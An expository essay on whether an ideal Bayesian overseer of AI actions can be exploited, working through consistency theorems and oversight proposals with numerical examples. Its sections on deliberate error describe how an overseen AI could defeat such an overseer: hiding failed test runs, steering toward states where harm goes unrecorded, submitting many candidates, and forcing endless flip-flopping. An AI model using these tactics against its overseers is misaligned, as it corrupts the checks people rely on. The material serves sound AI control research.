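# Can an Ideal Bayesian Overseer Be Exploited? Inconsistency, Misspecification and Prior Sensitivity

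## What is an ideal Bayesian overseer, and what would an attack on it be?

In AI safety, an overseer is an evaluator that approves, vetoes or scores the actions of an AI system. It can be a person, a committee, another AI or a mathematical definition. Several proposals define the overseer mathematically as an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world before seeing any data, then revises them without error as data arrive, with no limit on computing time. Nobody can build such a reasoner, but researchers study it because they can prove theorems about it and because engineers might one day approximate it.

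Statisticians have known for decades that even a perfect Bayesian can converge to a falsehood, go wrong when none of its hypotheses is true, or reverse its verdict after a tiny change to its starting probabilities. Most of their theorems assume that the source of the data has no stake in what the observer concludes, but an AI under oversight may well have one. The fact that these failures can happen does not settle whether the AI, or anyone else, could cause them deliberately.

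### A small overseer, with numbers

Suppose an AI asks permission to run a maintenance script on a hospital's database. The overseer considers two hypotheses, that the script is sound and that it is faulty. If it is sound, a test run on a copy of the database has a 10% chance of producing a warning, and running it on the real database has a 1% chance of destroying records. If it is faulty, those chances are 50% and 40%. One in five similar scripts has turned out faulty, so the overseer's prior, meaning its starting probabilities, is 80% for sound and 20% for faulty. The overseer vetoes any action whose probability of harm exceeds 5%.

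Bayes' rule gives the revised probabilities, called the posterior. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

The overseer multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability that hypothesis assigns to the data, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. After three clean test runs, the product is 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.583 for the sound hypothesis and 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025 for the faulty one. Rescaling gives probabilities of 95.9% and 4.1%. The probability of harm is then 0.959 × 1% + 0.041 × 40%, or 2.6%, so the overseer approves.

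| Test runs so far | Probability that the script is faulty | Probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 8.8% | veto |
| one clean | 12.2% | 5.8% | veto |
| two clean | 7.2% | 3.8% | approve |
| three clean | 4.1% | 2.6% | approve |
| two clean, one warning | 27.8% | 11.9% | veto |

The order of the runs doesn't matter. Each clean run multiplies the odds in favour of "sound" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each warning divides them by five, so one warning outweighs two clean runs.

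A Bayesian's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it considers, which here has two members. The 2.6% is an example of a Bayes mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by each hypothesis's current probability. After three clean runs, the same mixture gives a probability of 11.6% for a warning on the next run, which neither hypothesis would give on its own.

How quickly data separate two hypotheses depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the expected log-likelihood advantage of one distribution $p$ over another $q$, on data that $p$ generates:

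$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

For one test run, with natural logarithms, the divergence of "sound" from "faulty" is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence of "faulty" from "sound" is about 0.51. So, on average, evidence for the correct hypothesis accumulates somewhat faster when the script is faulty than when it is sound. The asymmetry can be far larger. If $q$ gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under $p$, the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is infinite, while the divergence of $q$ from $p$ may be tiny.

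### Realizability and the universal prior

So far we have assumed that one of the two hypotheses is true. This assumption is called realizability, and it requires the true hypothesis to be in the class with a prior above zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. If the script triggers warnings in 30% of test runs and neither hypothesis has that rate, no amount of testing will give the 30% hypothesis any weight. Statisticians call this misspecification.

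One could add more hypotheses for a hospital script, but realizability is a very strong assumption for an overseer of capable AI systems, which has to model people, institutions and the AI itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises the possibility that such an agent cannot store even one valid hypothesis about how that world works.

The most ambitious answer is to put every computable hypothesis in the class. The universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, does this. It gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the program that computes it, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that to predict what follows 0101, one adds up the weights of all the programs that print 01010 and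 compares the total with that for 01011. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent description. If a universal computer is fed random bits as its program, the probability that the universal prior assigns to a string is the chance that the output begins with that string.

This guarantees realizability for any world that a program can describe, but no computer can evaluate the mixture exactly. A world in which such an overseer's verdicts affect what happens next is generally not computable either, so it may fall outside the class.

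### Evaluators defined in ideal terms

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He described what he believed to be the first precise AI goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that would identify the right values, instead of a list of values.

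*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a procedure for defining an AI's goal. The procedure starts with high-resolution data about a real human and defines a virtual human as the simplest system that would match those data. The AI's goal is the value function this virtual human would report if he had enormous computing power and could make copies of himself. The AI does not have to run this thought experiment, which would take far too long, but it does have to reason about the outcome.

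The idealized inference is the step of finding "the simplest system that would match". Many systems would match any finite record of a person. Some are good models of that person, but others would behave differently from the person outside the record. Choosing the simplest is in effect Bayesian inference under the universal prior, except that it keeps only the top-ranked hypothesis. If that hypothesis is not a good model of the person, something else does all the deliberation afterwards. Christiano (2011) had discussed the dangers of definitions like this four months earlier, in *Hazards for formal specifications*.

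Indirect normativity scores whole worlds, and Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* extends the method to single actions. The value of an action is how good Christiano would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, so the idealized Christiano is an overseer in the full sense. Christiano argues that the reflection needs to be only as wise as the AI it guides, since a consequence that the AI cannot foresee cannot affect its choice. The word "overseer" appears in a related proposal of his, which *Superintelligence 21* quotes. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh, the overseer, is an ordinary man, but Arthur acts on an inference about him, so an error in that inference can affect Arthur's choice in the same way as an error by Hugh.

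*formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, also defines a function that scores actions. Their scheme starts from a computer file that contains a question, asks what would have happened if the file had contained a different question, and reads off the answer that people would have produced. To express this mathematically, the definition has to locate the file within a description of all possible worlds, with more weight on simpler ways of locating it. Leake and Persson worried that an attacker could plant a duplicate of the file and make the search find that instead, so they added a preference for the matching world-state closest in time.

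Two more recent constructions are closer to current machine learning. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that computes a posterior over theories of the world and rejects an action when an upper bound on the probability that it causes harm is too high. The bound holds only if the true theory has a nonzero prior. Cohen and colleagues analyse a Bayesian imitator, which is a Bayes mixture conditioned on the past actions of trusted humans. The imitator acts as a scorer, because an agent incurs a KL-divergence penalty for behaviour to which the imitator assigns low probability.

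It is useful to define an ideal evaluator, even one that no one can run, because doing so makes the analysis precise and helps to sort failures by cause. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from 2020, argues that "future AI" is an informal idea, and that analysis of it is hand-waving unless researchers replace it with a well-defined algorithm, even an intractable one. When a real monitoring system approves something disastrous, the reason might be too little computing power, a bug, poor training or a bad specification. An ideal Bayesian has no bugs and unlimited computing time, so any failure must come from its definition: the prior, the hypotheses, the data or the rule that turns a posterior into a verdict. Conclusions about the ideal apply less strictly to real systems, because an approximation may have failures that the ideal lacks and may avoid some that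 the ideal has, for instance by never representing a strange hypothesis.

### Bad luck and deliberate error

In the script example, the overseer could rule after exactly three test runs and approve only if all three are clean. A faulty script produces three clean runs one time in eight, so the overseer will sometimes approve one. That is bad luck rather than a mistake by the overseer, because its posterior gives an approved script a 4.1% chance of being faulty, and in the long run 4.1% of the scripts it approves will be.

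An attack is a way of deliberately raising that error rate. How far an adversary can raise it depends on what they can influence, and there are four broad possibilities.

An adversary may choose which evidence the overseer sees. If its script is faulty, it can keep testing until it has three clean runs, which takes six runs on average, and report only those three. The reports are all true, but if the overseer assumes there were no other runs, it arrives at 4.1% as before and approves the script. A faulty script would pass three runs by chance one time in eight, but this selection gets it approved every time. More crudely, an adversary may falsify the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a setting in which the record of harm is reliable except in certain hard-to-reach states of the world, so an agent could steer towards those states and have real harm recorded as no harm.

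An adversary may choose the actions or questions that reach the overseer. The 4.1% probability that an approved script is faulty is correct for scripts from the pool behind the prior, where one in five is faulty. If an adversary submits only faulty scripts, every script the overseer approves is faulty. If it submits twenty, the chance that at least one is approved is 93%, even with honest tests. The adversary doesn't need to know the overseer's weaknesses, because trying many candidates will find them. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme case, the "marketing world", which is a possible future that an optimizer has selected for how good it looks to an inspector and which may be terrible in every other respect. An optimizer can likewise search for behaviour that a Bayesian imitator of humans has too little data to rule out.

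An attacker may influence how someone writes down the prior or the model. If the prior probability of "faulty" is cut from 20% to 5%, the overseer approves the script with no tests, at a 3.0% probability of harm. It also approves after one warning in three runs, at 3.9%. The universal prior leaves a choice open too, because program length depends on the programming language. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists lengths of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes for programs that run Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid. The shortest and longest differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which the prior converts into a factor of $2^{720}$. The priors based on any two general-purpose languages agree up to some constant factor, but that factor need not be small.

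A hypothesis in the prior may also describe the adversary itself. The universal prior includes programs that simulate universes, possibly with inhabitants who would predict our data accurately for a time and then mislead whoever relies on the predictions. Such an adversary would need no contact with the overseer's sensors, its programmers or the AI under review, which makes it the strangest of the four and the hardest to assess.

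An AI can have more than one of these kinds of access. For example, an AI that both proposes actions and runs the tests on them has two, and this arrangement is not unusual.

A theorem about Bayesian failure typically states that the posterior goes wrong for certain priors and certain sources of data. To turn it into an attack, one has to show that an adversary with some particular access could produce those conditions within the amount of data an overseer would actually see. How common a failure is doesn't settle how useful it is to an adversary. A failure with a one-in-eight chance of occurring is tolerable when the scripts arise by chance, but an adversary with twenty tries is close to certain to cause it. A failure that affects nearly every prior could still be almost useless to an adversary who can't choose which falsehood the overseer ends up believing.

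## What is a Bayesian guaranteed to learn?

An adversary who wants to mislead an ideal Bayesian has to find a gap in the strong guarantees of Bayesian updating. Most of these guarantees concern posterior consistency. A posterior is consistent if, as data accumulate, nearly all its probability ends up on hypotheses very close to the true one. The overseer that considered only two warning rates for a script, 10% and 50%, could never learn a true rate of 30%. Would enough test runs lead it to 30% if its prior instead covered every rate from 0% to 100% evenly?

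### Convergence to the truth

Joseph Doob gave the first general answer in 1949. He assumed that the observations are independent draws from one distribution in the hypothesis class, and that no two hypotheses describe the same distribution. He showed that, under mild technical conditions, the posterior is then consistent for every possible truth outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

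Doob only outlined a proof, which Miller (2018) gives in full in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the overseer's own prior, and the data are then generated from that hypothesis. The overseer's probability for any statement is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, because an overseer that expected its probability to be higher tomorrow should raise it today. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 can't swing back and forth forever, so the probability converges. It converges to the right answer because an infinite record of data would contain the long-run frequency of every kind of outcome. Those frequencies determine the distribution, which in turn determines the hypothesis.

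Doob's theorem is limited by its assumption that nature picks the truth from the prior. An overseer certain of a 10% warning rate satisfies the theorem, because its prior gives all other rates together a probability of zero. Miller thinks this objection misses the point, since a well-chosen prior does much better. If the hypotheses have finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has zero volume. But *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) emphasizes that the theorem does not identify the members of that set. In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014) prove a stronger version of the theorem, but warn that the set can be quite large when there are infinitely many parameters. Shalizi (2009) adds in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent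 Data and Misspecified Models* that the truth usually has prior probability zero, so it could lie in the exceptional set. For example, an even prior over warning rates gives exactly 30% a probability of zero, so Doob's theorem alone does not answer our question.

This difficulty does not arise if the overseer has a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one and gives it positive prior probability, because a set with prior probability zero cannot contain such a hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues use this argument to show that the posterior probability of the true theory converges to one when the data are independent.

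For uncountable classes, the statistician Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that a Bayesian will learn any particular truth $h^*$ that meets two conditions. First, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior must give positive probability to the KL neighbourhood of $h^*$, meaning the set of hypotheses $h$ with $\mathrm{KL}(h^* \,\|\, h) < \varepsilon$. Second, there must be a statistical test that distinguishes $h^*$ from all the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood at once, with error rates that go to zero. Her theorem also assumes independent data.

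To see why this is enough, write the posterior probability of being far from the truth as a ratio:

$$P(\text{far} \mid D) = \frac{\int_{\text{far}} R_n(h)\, dP(h)}{\int R_n(h)\, dP(h)}, \qquad R_n(h) = \frac{P(D \mid h)}{P(D \mid h^*)}$$

A hypothesis within $\varepsilon$ of the truth has a likelihood ratio $R_n$ that shrinks no faster than roughly $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Since the prior gives weight to such hypotheses for every $\varepsilon$, the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For independent data, repeating the test on many blocks of observations makes its errors exponentially rare, so the numerator shrinks exponentially and the ratio of numerator to denominator goes to zero.

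The even prior meets this condition. Warning rates from about 24% to 37% are within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the 30% rate, and the prior gives that range a probability of 13%. A smaller $\varepsilon$ narrows the range, but its prior probability stays positive, so the overseer learns the 30% rate.

Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2017) gives an example in which the data fall in an interval of known width but unknown location. Any two locations are infinitely far apart in KL divergence, so no prior satisfies the condition, but the posterior is still consistent. Kleijn also suggests that Doob's theorem may be all a Bayesian needs, but that anyone who wants convergence for a fixed truth has to restrict the prior. The designers of an overseer want that stronger assurance because the AI they are worried about is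 fixed, not a random draw from their prior. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that, without the KL condition, even a prior that covers the whole hypothesis space can lead to a false conclusion.

### Agreement between observers

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions rather than hypotheses. Let $P$ and $Q$ be probability distributions over infinite sequences of data. Suppose that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, which means that any event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Then, with probability one under $Q$, their predictions for the entire future merge as data accumulate, which means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero.

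QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* works through the proof, which tracks the ratio of the probability of the data so far under $Q$ to its probability under $P$. This ratio is a martingale under $P$ and converges to a finite limit, which is positive with probability one under $Q$. Once the ratio has nearly stopped moving, the two distributions must give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next, since a substantial disagreement would probably move it again.

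Suppose $Q$ is the truth and $P$ is the overseer's Bayes mixture. If the mixture gives the truth positive weight $w$, it gives every event at least $w$ times its true probability. Absolute continuity therefore holds, and by the theorem the overseer's predictions become correct. The theorem doesn't require independent data, which matters when an AI's actions affect later observations.

Absolute continuity is easy to violate. In an example from *Understanding the merging of opinions*, Ann is certain that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and Bob is certain that it is fair. Their forecasts never get any closer, because each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects. QuantEcon simulated two less dogmatic observers, who initially expected 11% and 89% heads, and showed both the same tosses of a coin with a 65% chance of heads. After 600 tosses, their forecasts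 for the next toss differed by about one percentage point. The theorem does not strictly apply even here, because both priors assign probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, so QuantEcon uses a different theorem to explain the convergence.

Merging also applies only to predictions of what the observers will see. A comment on *Understanding the merging of opinions* describes a man who keeps reporting that a coin has landed heads. Either the coin always lands heads or the man reports only heads. Alice thinks the first explanation is twice as likely as the second, and Bob thinks the reverse. Every report fits both explanations equally well, so they disagree about the coin forever. The commenter says the theorem's conditions fail here, but I think its conclusion holds, because Alice and Bob both expect the next report to be heads.

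An overseer can face the same problem with harm. If two theories make the same predictions about everything its sensors record and differ only about whether anyone was hurt, no amount of sensor data will change the odds between them.

Strategic behaviour makes absolute continuity harder to take for granted. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) used the theorem to argue that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about how the game will go. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of convergence that clarifies the role of absolute continuity, and concluded that the result's relevance is doubtful. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, replaces the assumption with a betting game. Either two forecasters' forecasts converge or at least one of the forecasters, possibly the overseer, is discredited, meaning that a gambler with a limited stake could increase their money without limit by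 betting at its odds.

### Two guarantees that hold at every moment

Limits are of little use to an overseer that has to rule on Tuesday. Two simpler results hold after any number of observations.

One concerns log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, measured in nats. The mixture's probability $M(D)$ for the data is a sum over hypotheses, and one term of that sum is $w\,P(D \mid h)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of $h$. So $M(D) \ge w\,P(D \mid h)$, and taking logarithms gives

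$$-\ln M(D) \;\le\; -\ln P(D \mid h) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

If a hypothesis $h$ has prior weight $w$, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of $h$ by more than $\ln(1/w)$. For a weight of one in a million, this limit is 13.8 nats, however many observations there are. In the script example, the overseer's loss after three clean runs exceeds that of the "sound" hypothesis by 0.18 nats, and the limit is 0.22.

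This bound does not require any hypothesis to be true. It holds for every data sequence, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the prior. The adversary can still influence when the loss occurs. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. The overseer will then give the actual outcome a probability of one-half or less at most 19 times. But the entire loss the bound allows, 13.8 nats, could also come from a single forecast, if the overseer gives a one-in-a-million chance to a disaster that then happens. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis with this weight is a program of about 20 bits. A program that describes our world would presumably be much longer, which would make the bound looser.

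The other guarantee does require realizability. If the truth has positive prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues prove this by looking at the inverse of the truth's posterior, $W_t = 1/p_t$. When the next observation is $z$, Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cdot \frac{M(z)}{P^*(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ and $P^*(z)$ are the probabilities that the mixture and the truth gave to $z$. To find the expected value of the fraction, weight it by $P^*(z)$ and add up over the outcomes that are possible under the truth. The $P^*(z)$ cancels, leaving a sum of mixture probabilities, which is at most one. So $W_t$ is a supermartingale: on average it never rises.

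Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative supermartingale has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a stock whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a $\delta$ chance of multiplying by $1/\delta$, an investor could buy now, sell when it got there, and profit on average, which is impossible. When the truth's posterior falls to $\delta$ times its prior, $W_t$ has multiplied by $1/\delta$, so the chance that the posterior ever falls that far is at most $\delta$.

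Bayesian updating limits how often an AI can get a faulty script approved by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose the AI must report every test run but can ask for a ruling whenever it likes. The overseer approves once its probability that the script is faulty falls below about 10.3%, which is 51% of the 20% prior. By Ville's inequality, the AI can get the faulty script approved at most 51% of the time, however long it keeps testing. The exact figure is about 31%, compared with 12.5% if the overseer rules after exactly three runs, and 100% if the AI can hide the runs that went badly.

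The bound only limits how low the true hypothesis's posterior can fall, and that posterior can stay low forever if a false hypothesis makes the same predictions. But the true hypothesis is never ruled out, so a cautious overseer can still take it into account. Bengio and colleagues base their guardrail on this.

### Belot's complaint

All these convergence theorems allow exceptions, and a Bayesian gives the exceptions probability zero. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) argues that this is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality.

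His main example is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, revealed one digit at a time. The Bayesian has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property that no finite stretch can settle, such as being periodic or eventually constant. For instance, an overseer might read a daily log in which 1 means that an incident occurred, and ask whether incidents will eventually stop for good. Suppose it gives 50% to the hypothesis that each day has an even chance of an incident forever. It divides the other 50% among hypotheses that each day has an even chance until incidents stop for good, with 25% on no incidents from day one onward, 12.5% on none from day two onward, and so on.

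Suppose an adversary controls the incidents and causes one on day 10. On day 21 the overseer's probability that incidents will stop for good rises above one-half. The adversary causes another incident on day 22, and the probability drops to about one in four million. It passes one-half again on day 45, so the adversary causes a third incident on day 46, and the next opportunity comes on day 93. This can go on forever, although each wait is about twice as long as the one before. Belot shows that this strategy works against any open-minded prior, meaning one that no finite amount of data can commit irrevocably to an answer. A prior that isn't open-minded also fails on infinitely many sequences, because some finite data commit it to an answer that later data can make wrong.

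He then shows that, for an open-minded prior, failure is typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string of digits can be extended to a longer finite string that no sequence in the set begins with. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set. The sequences on which an open-minded prior avoids endless flip-flopping form a meagre set, even though the prior gives that set probability one.

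It isn't obvious that we should care about topological typicality. The sequences in which half the digits are ones in the long run also form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. For data from a non-adversarial source, I would judge typicality by probability rather than topology.

But Belot also describes meagre sets through a game in which two players take turns adding finite blocks of digits to a sequence. A set is meagre exactly when the player who moves second can always keep the finished sequence out of it. So if failure is typical, an adversary who can occasionally insert a block of data can make the overseer flip-flop forever, whatever data arrive in between.

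Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed at such problems. They are as confident about these problems as about estimating the bias of a coin, where success is assured. He does not blame them for failing, because every other method fails at these problems too.

Belot argues that these failures are not sceptical fantasies that a reasonable person may ignore. In his example, observation eventually rules out every false sequence, whereas it could never rule out the hypothesis that life is a dream. One could also respond by forbidding open-minded priors. Belot answers that someone who observes a possibly chaotic physical system may have good reason never to settle whether its behaviour is periodic.

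In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger argues that the worry largely disappears if one considers learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. This is a good reply for an overseer whose questions can be answered within a fixed period, such as whether a script will destroy records this year. *Pride and Probability* narrows the worry by identifying several classes of problems for which convergence is topologically typical, but it also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which convergence is not typical.

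Others have tried to allow for modesty by changing the rules of probability. *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains that certainty of convergence follows from countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Adam Elga, as well as Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, proposed "modest" priors that drop this rule, so they can give failure a positive probability. But this may create a worse problem, as *Deceptive Credences* (2020) reports that these priors can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

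Belot gives another example that doesn't depend on questions about the infinite future. A forecaster announces the probability of snow each day, and it snows exactly when that probability is below 50%. The forecaster gives the actual weather a probability of one-half or less every day, so it loses at least 0.69 nats a day and its total loss grows without limit. By the log-loss bound, no hypothesis with positive prior weight can predict this weather with certainty. An adversary that can compute the forecasts and respond to them therefore beats the Bayesian because the prior leaves that adversary out.

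### An overseer cannot foresee its own inconsistency

If the data are enough to distinguish its hypotheses in the long run, the overseer assigns probability zero to its posterior converging to a falsehood. It does so before any data arrive and after a million observations, whether its prior is excellent or terrible, so the designers learn nothing about the prior by asking the overseer for this probability.

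The overseer can foresee some kinds of ignorance. Belot gives the example of someone who hears only the results of coin tosses and has to work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A Bayesian will admit that it may never learn the denomination. The overseer can likewise report that its sensors cannot distinguish two theories of harm, provided both theories are in its class. But it cannot give any weight to the possibility that plentiful, informative data will mislead it.

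Any warning has to come from outside the overseer. Someone with a different prior can bet against the overseer's forecasts and see whether they make money, though this takes time and works only for outcomes that both can observe. The designers can also check whether the prior meets a condition such as Schwartz's before they switch the overseer on. They don't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to check the condition for every hypothesis they consider possible, and they may not have considered an adversary.

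## How can unlimited data lead a Bayesian to a false conclusion?

Suppose observations can take only finitely many values, like the faces of a die. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman proved that the posterior is then consistent exactly when the truth lies in the prior's support, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. He also showed that with infinitely many possible values, the prior can meet this condition and the posterior can still converge to something other than the truth with probability one.

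### Close to the truth, but ruled out

The problem comes from how neighbourhoods are defined. Two distributions on the whole numbers are close in the usual sense if they give nearly the same probability to each number. They can still be infinitely far apart in KL divergence if one gives probability zero to a rare outcome that the other allows. A Bayesian that sees this outcome once permanently rules out the distribution that gave it probability zero, however accurate that distribution was about everything else. With a six-sided die this can't happen near the truth, because any distribution close enough to the true one gives positive probability to every face that can come up.

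Here is a simplified version of the failure. Suppose an overseer grades incidents by severity on a scale 1, 2, 3, … with no upper limit, and each level is in fact half as common as the one below it. The prior gives 50% to a wrong hypothesis $Q$, under which each level is only a quarter as common as the one below. It divides the other 50% among hypotheses $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$, where $T_m$ has the right proportions up to level $m$ and gives probability zero to every higher level. The probabilities under $T_{20}$ are all within one in a million of the true ones, and later hypotheses are closer still, so the truth is in the prior's support.

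Suppose the worst of the first 100 incidents is level 7, which is typical. Only $Q$ and the hypotheses from $T_7$ onwards survive. The KL divergence of the truth from $Q$ is ln(4/3), so after 100 incidents the likelihood of $Q$ is about $(3/4)^{100}$, or $3 \times 10^{-13}$, times that of the truth. If the prior weight of $T_m$ is proportional to $2^{-m}$, the posterior odds still favour the surviving $T_m$ over $Q$ by tens of billions to one. If it is proportional to $2^{-4^m}$, the surviving $T_m$ started with a combined share of roughly $2^{-16380}$, so $Q$ has almost all the posterior probability. Under this second prior, as data accumulate, the relative likelihood of $Q$ shrinks exponentially, but the combined prior weight of the surviving $T_m$ shrinks faster, so the overseer becomes certain of $Q$.

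Freedman's theorem is much more general. For any true distribution with infinitely many possible outcomes and any false distribution, there is a prior that has the truth in its support but whose posterior converges to the false distribution. In Kleijn's account of the construction, the prior puts its weight on two sequences of distributions, one approaching the truth and the other approaching the falsehood. Freedman used the truth to design the second sequence so that, as data arrive, weight shifts from each member to the next. He then made the prior weights of the first sequence fall so fast that the second sequence dominates the posterior. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) recall an example from the 1963 paper in which the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior concentrates on 3/4, which puts the mean wrong by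 a factor of three.

Freedman attributed the failure to prejudice about the tails, the rare outcomes far out in the distribution. A finite sample contains only finitely many outcomes, but the posterior must assign probabilities to every possible outcome, so the prior fills in the rest. He also found priors without this defect. The designer specifies any opinion about the first $N$ outcomes, then gives each later outcome a random fraction of the probability that remains. Under mild conditions on these fractions, the posterior is consistent whatever the true distribution is. Since $N$ can be as large as the designer likes, priors of this kind can approximate any prior arbitrarily closely.

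### How rare is success?

In 1965 Freedman proved that, among all pairs of a true distribution on the whole numbers and a prior over such distributions, the consistent pairs form a meagre set. Belot later used this topological kind of rarity against Bayesians. The proof starts from a prior that puts some weight on a wrong distribution $Q$ and the rest on finitely many distributions that each rule out some outcome. If the truth allows every outcome, the data eventually eliminate all of these distributions except $Q$, which is left with all the posterior weight. Priors like this lie arbitrarily close to any prior, and Freedman extended the failure from them to all pairs outside a meagre set.

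For a typical pair, the posterior wanders rather than settling on one falsehood. For any distribution and any neighbourhood of it, there are sample sizes at which the posterior will, on average, have nearly all its probability in that neighbourhood.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the consistent stick-breaking priors also lie arbitrarily close to any prior. A designer is always near both a good prior and a bad one, and the theorem doesn't give the chance of choosing badly. As Kleijn points out, a condition on the prior separates the two, and Schwartz's KL condition is enough for consistency. In the severity example, $Q$ is at a KL divergence of 0.29 from the truth and every $T_m$ is at infinite divergence, so the prior puts no mass on KL neighbourhoods of the truth with radius below 0.29.

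### Finding the centre of some measurements

The best-known later example concerns a common statistical problem, estimating an unknown quantity $\theta$ from measurements that each equal $\theta$ plus a random error. The errors are symmetric around zero, but their distribution is unknown, so the analyst needs a prior over error distributions. A standard choice is the Dirichlet process. Its parameters are its mean $H$, which is the analyst's best guess at the error distribution, and its concentration $\alpha$, which is roughly the number of observations that the guess is worth.

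Every distribution generated by a Dirichlet process is discrete, with all its probability on a countable set of points, even when the base distribution $H$ is continuous. The model therefore predicts that exact values will recur. When they don't, it treats each new value as a fresh draw from $H$.

Diaconis and Freedman used the statistician Siddhartha Dalal's symmetric version of this prior. Its mean was a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. For some error distributions with three peaks, the tallest at zero, the estimate of $\theta$ never converges. In a large sample, it is close to $\theta + \gamma$ about half the time and close to $\theta - \gamma$ the other half, where $\gamma$ is a fixed nonzero number. The plain average of the measurements would have converged to $\theta$.

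Because the measurements contain no ties, the estimate is essentially the one an analyst would get by assuming Cauchy errors. This goes wrong if, for example, every error is close to either $+a$ or $-a$, with equal chances and $a > 1$. The best-fitting Cauchy centre minimizes the average of $\log[1 + (x-\theta)^2]$ over the data, but the true centre is a local maximum of that function, and the minima are $\sqrt{a^2-1}$ to either side. For $a = 2$, the estimate is off by about 1.73. Diaconis and Freedman argue that the same prior gives a consistent estimate if the error distribution has a single peak and falls away from it steadily enough.

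### Linero's example

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, removes the location problem altogether. The data are independent draws from a continuous distribution $P_0$, and the task is to learn $P_0$. The prior is a Dirichlet process whose mean $H$ is wrong. For a known $\alpha$, the estimate after $N$ observations is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N}\,H + \frac{N}{\alpha+N}\,(\text{observed frequencies})$$

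so the influence of $H$ fades as $N$ grows, and the posterior is consistent. But suppose the analyst doesn't know how far to trust $H$, and so puts a prior on $\alpha$ as well and lets the data determine it.

Under this model, the probability that $N$ observations are all different is

$$L_N(\alpha) = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+j}$$

The chance that ten observations all differ is 3% if $\alpha = 10$ and 65% if $\alpha = 100$, so ten different values favour $\alpha = 100$ by about 22 to one. A continuous $P_0$ never produces a tie, so every observation adds to the evidence for a large $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ puts more weight on $H$, even though the absence of ties has no bearing on whether $H$ is right.

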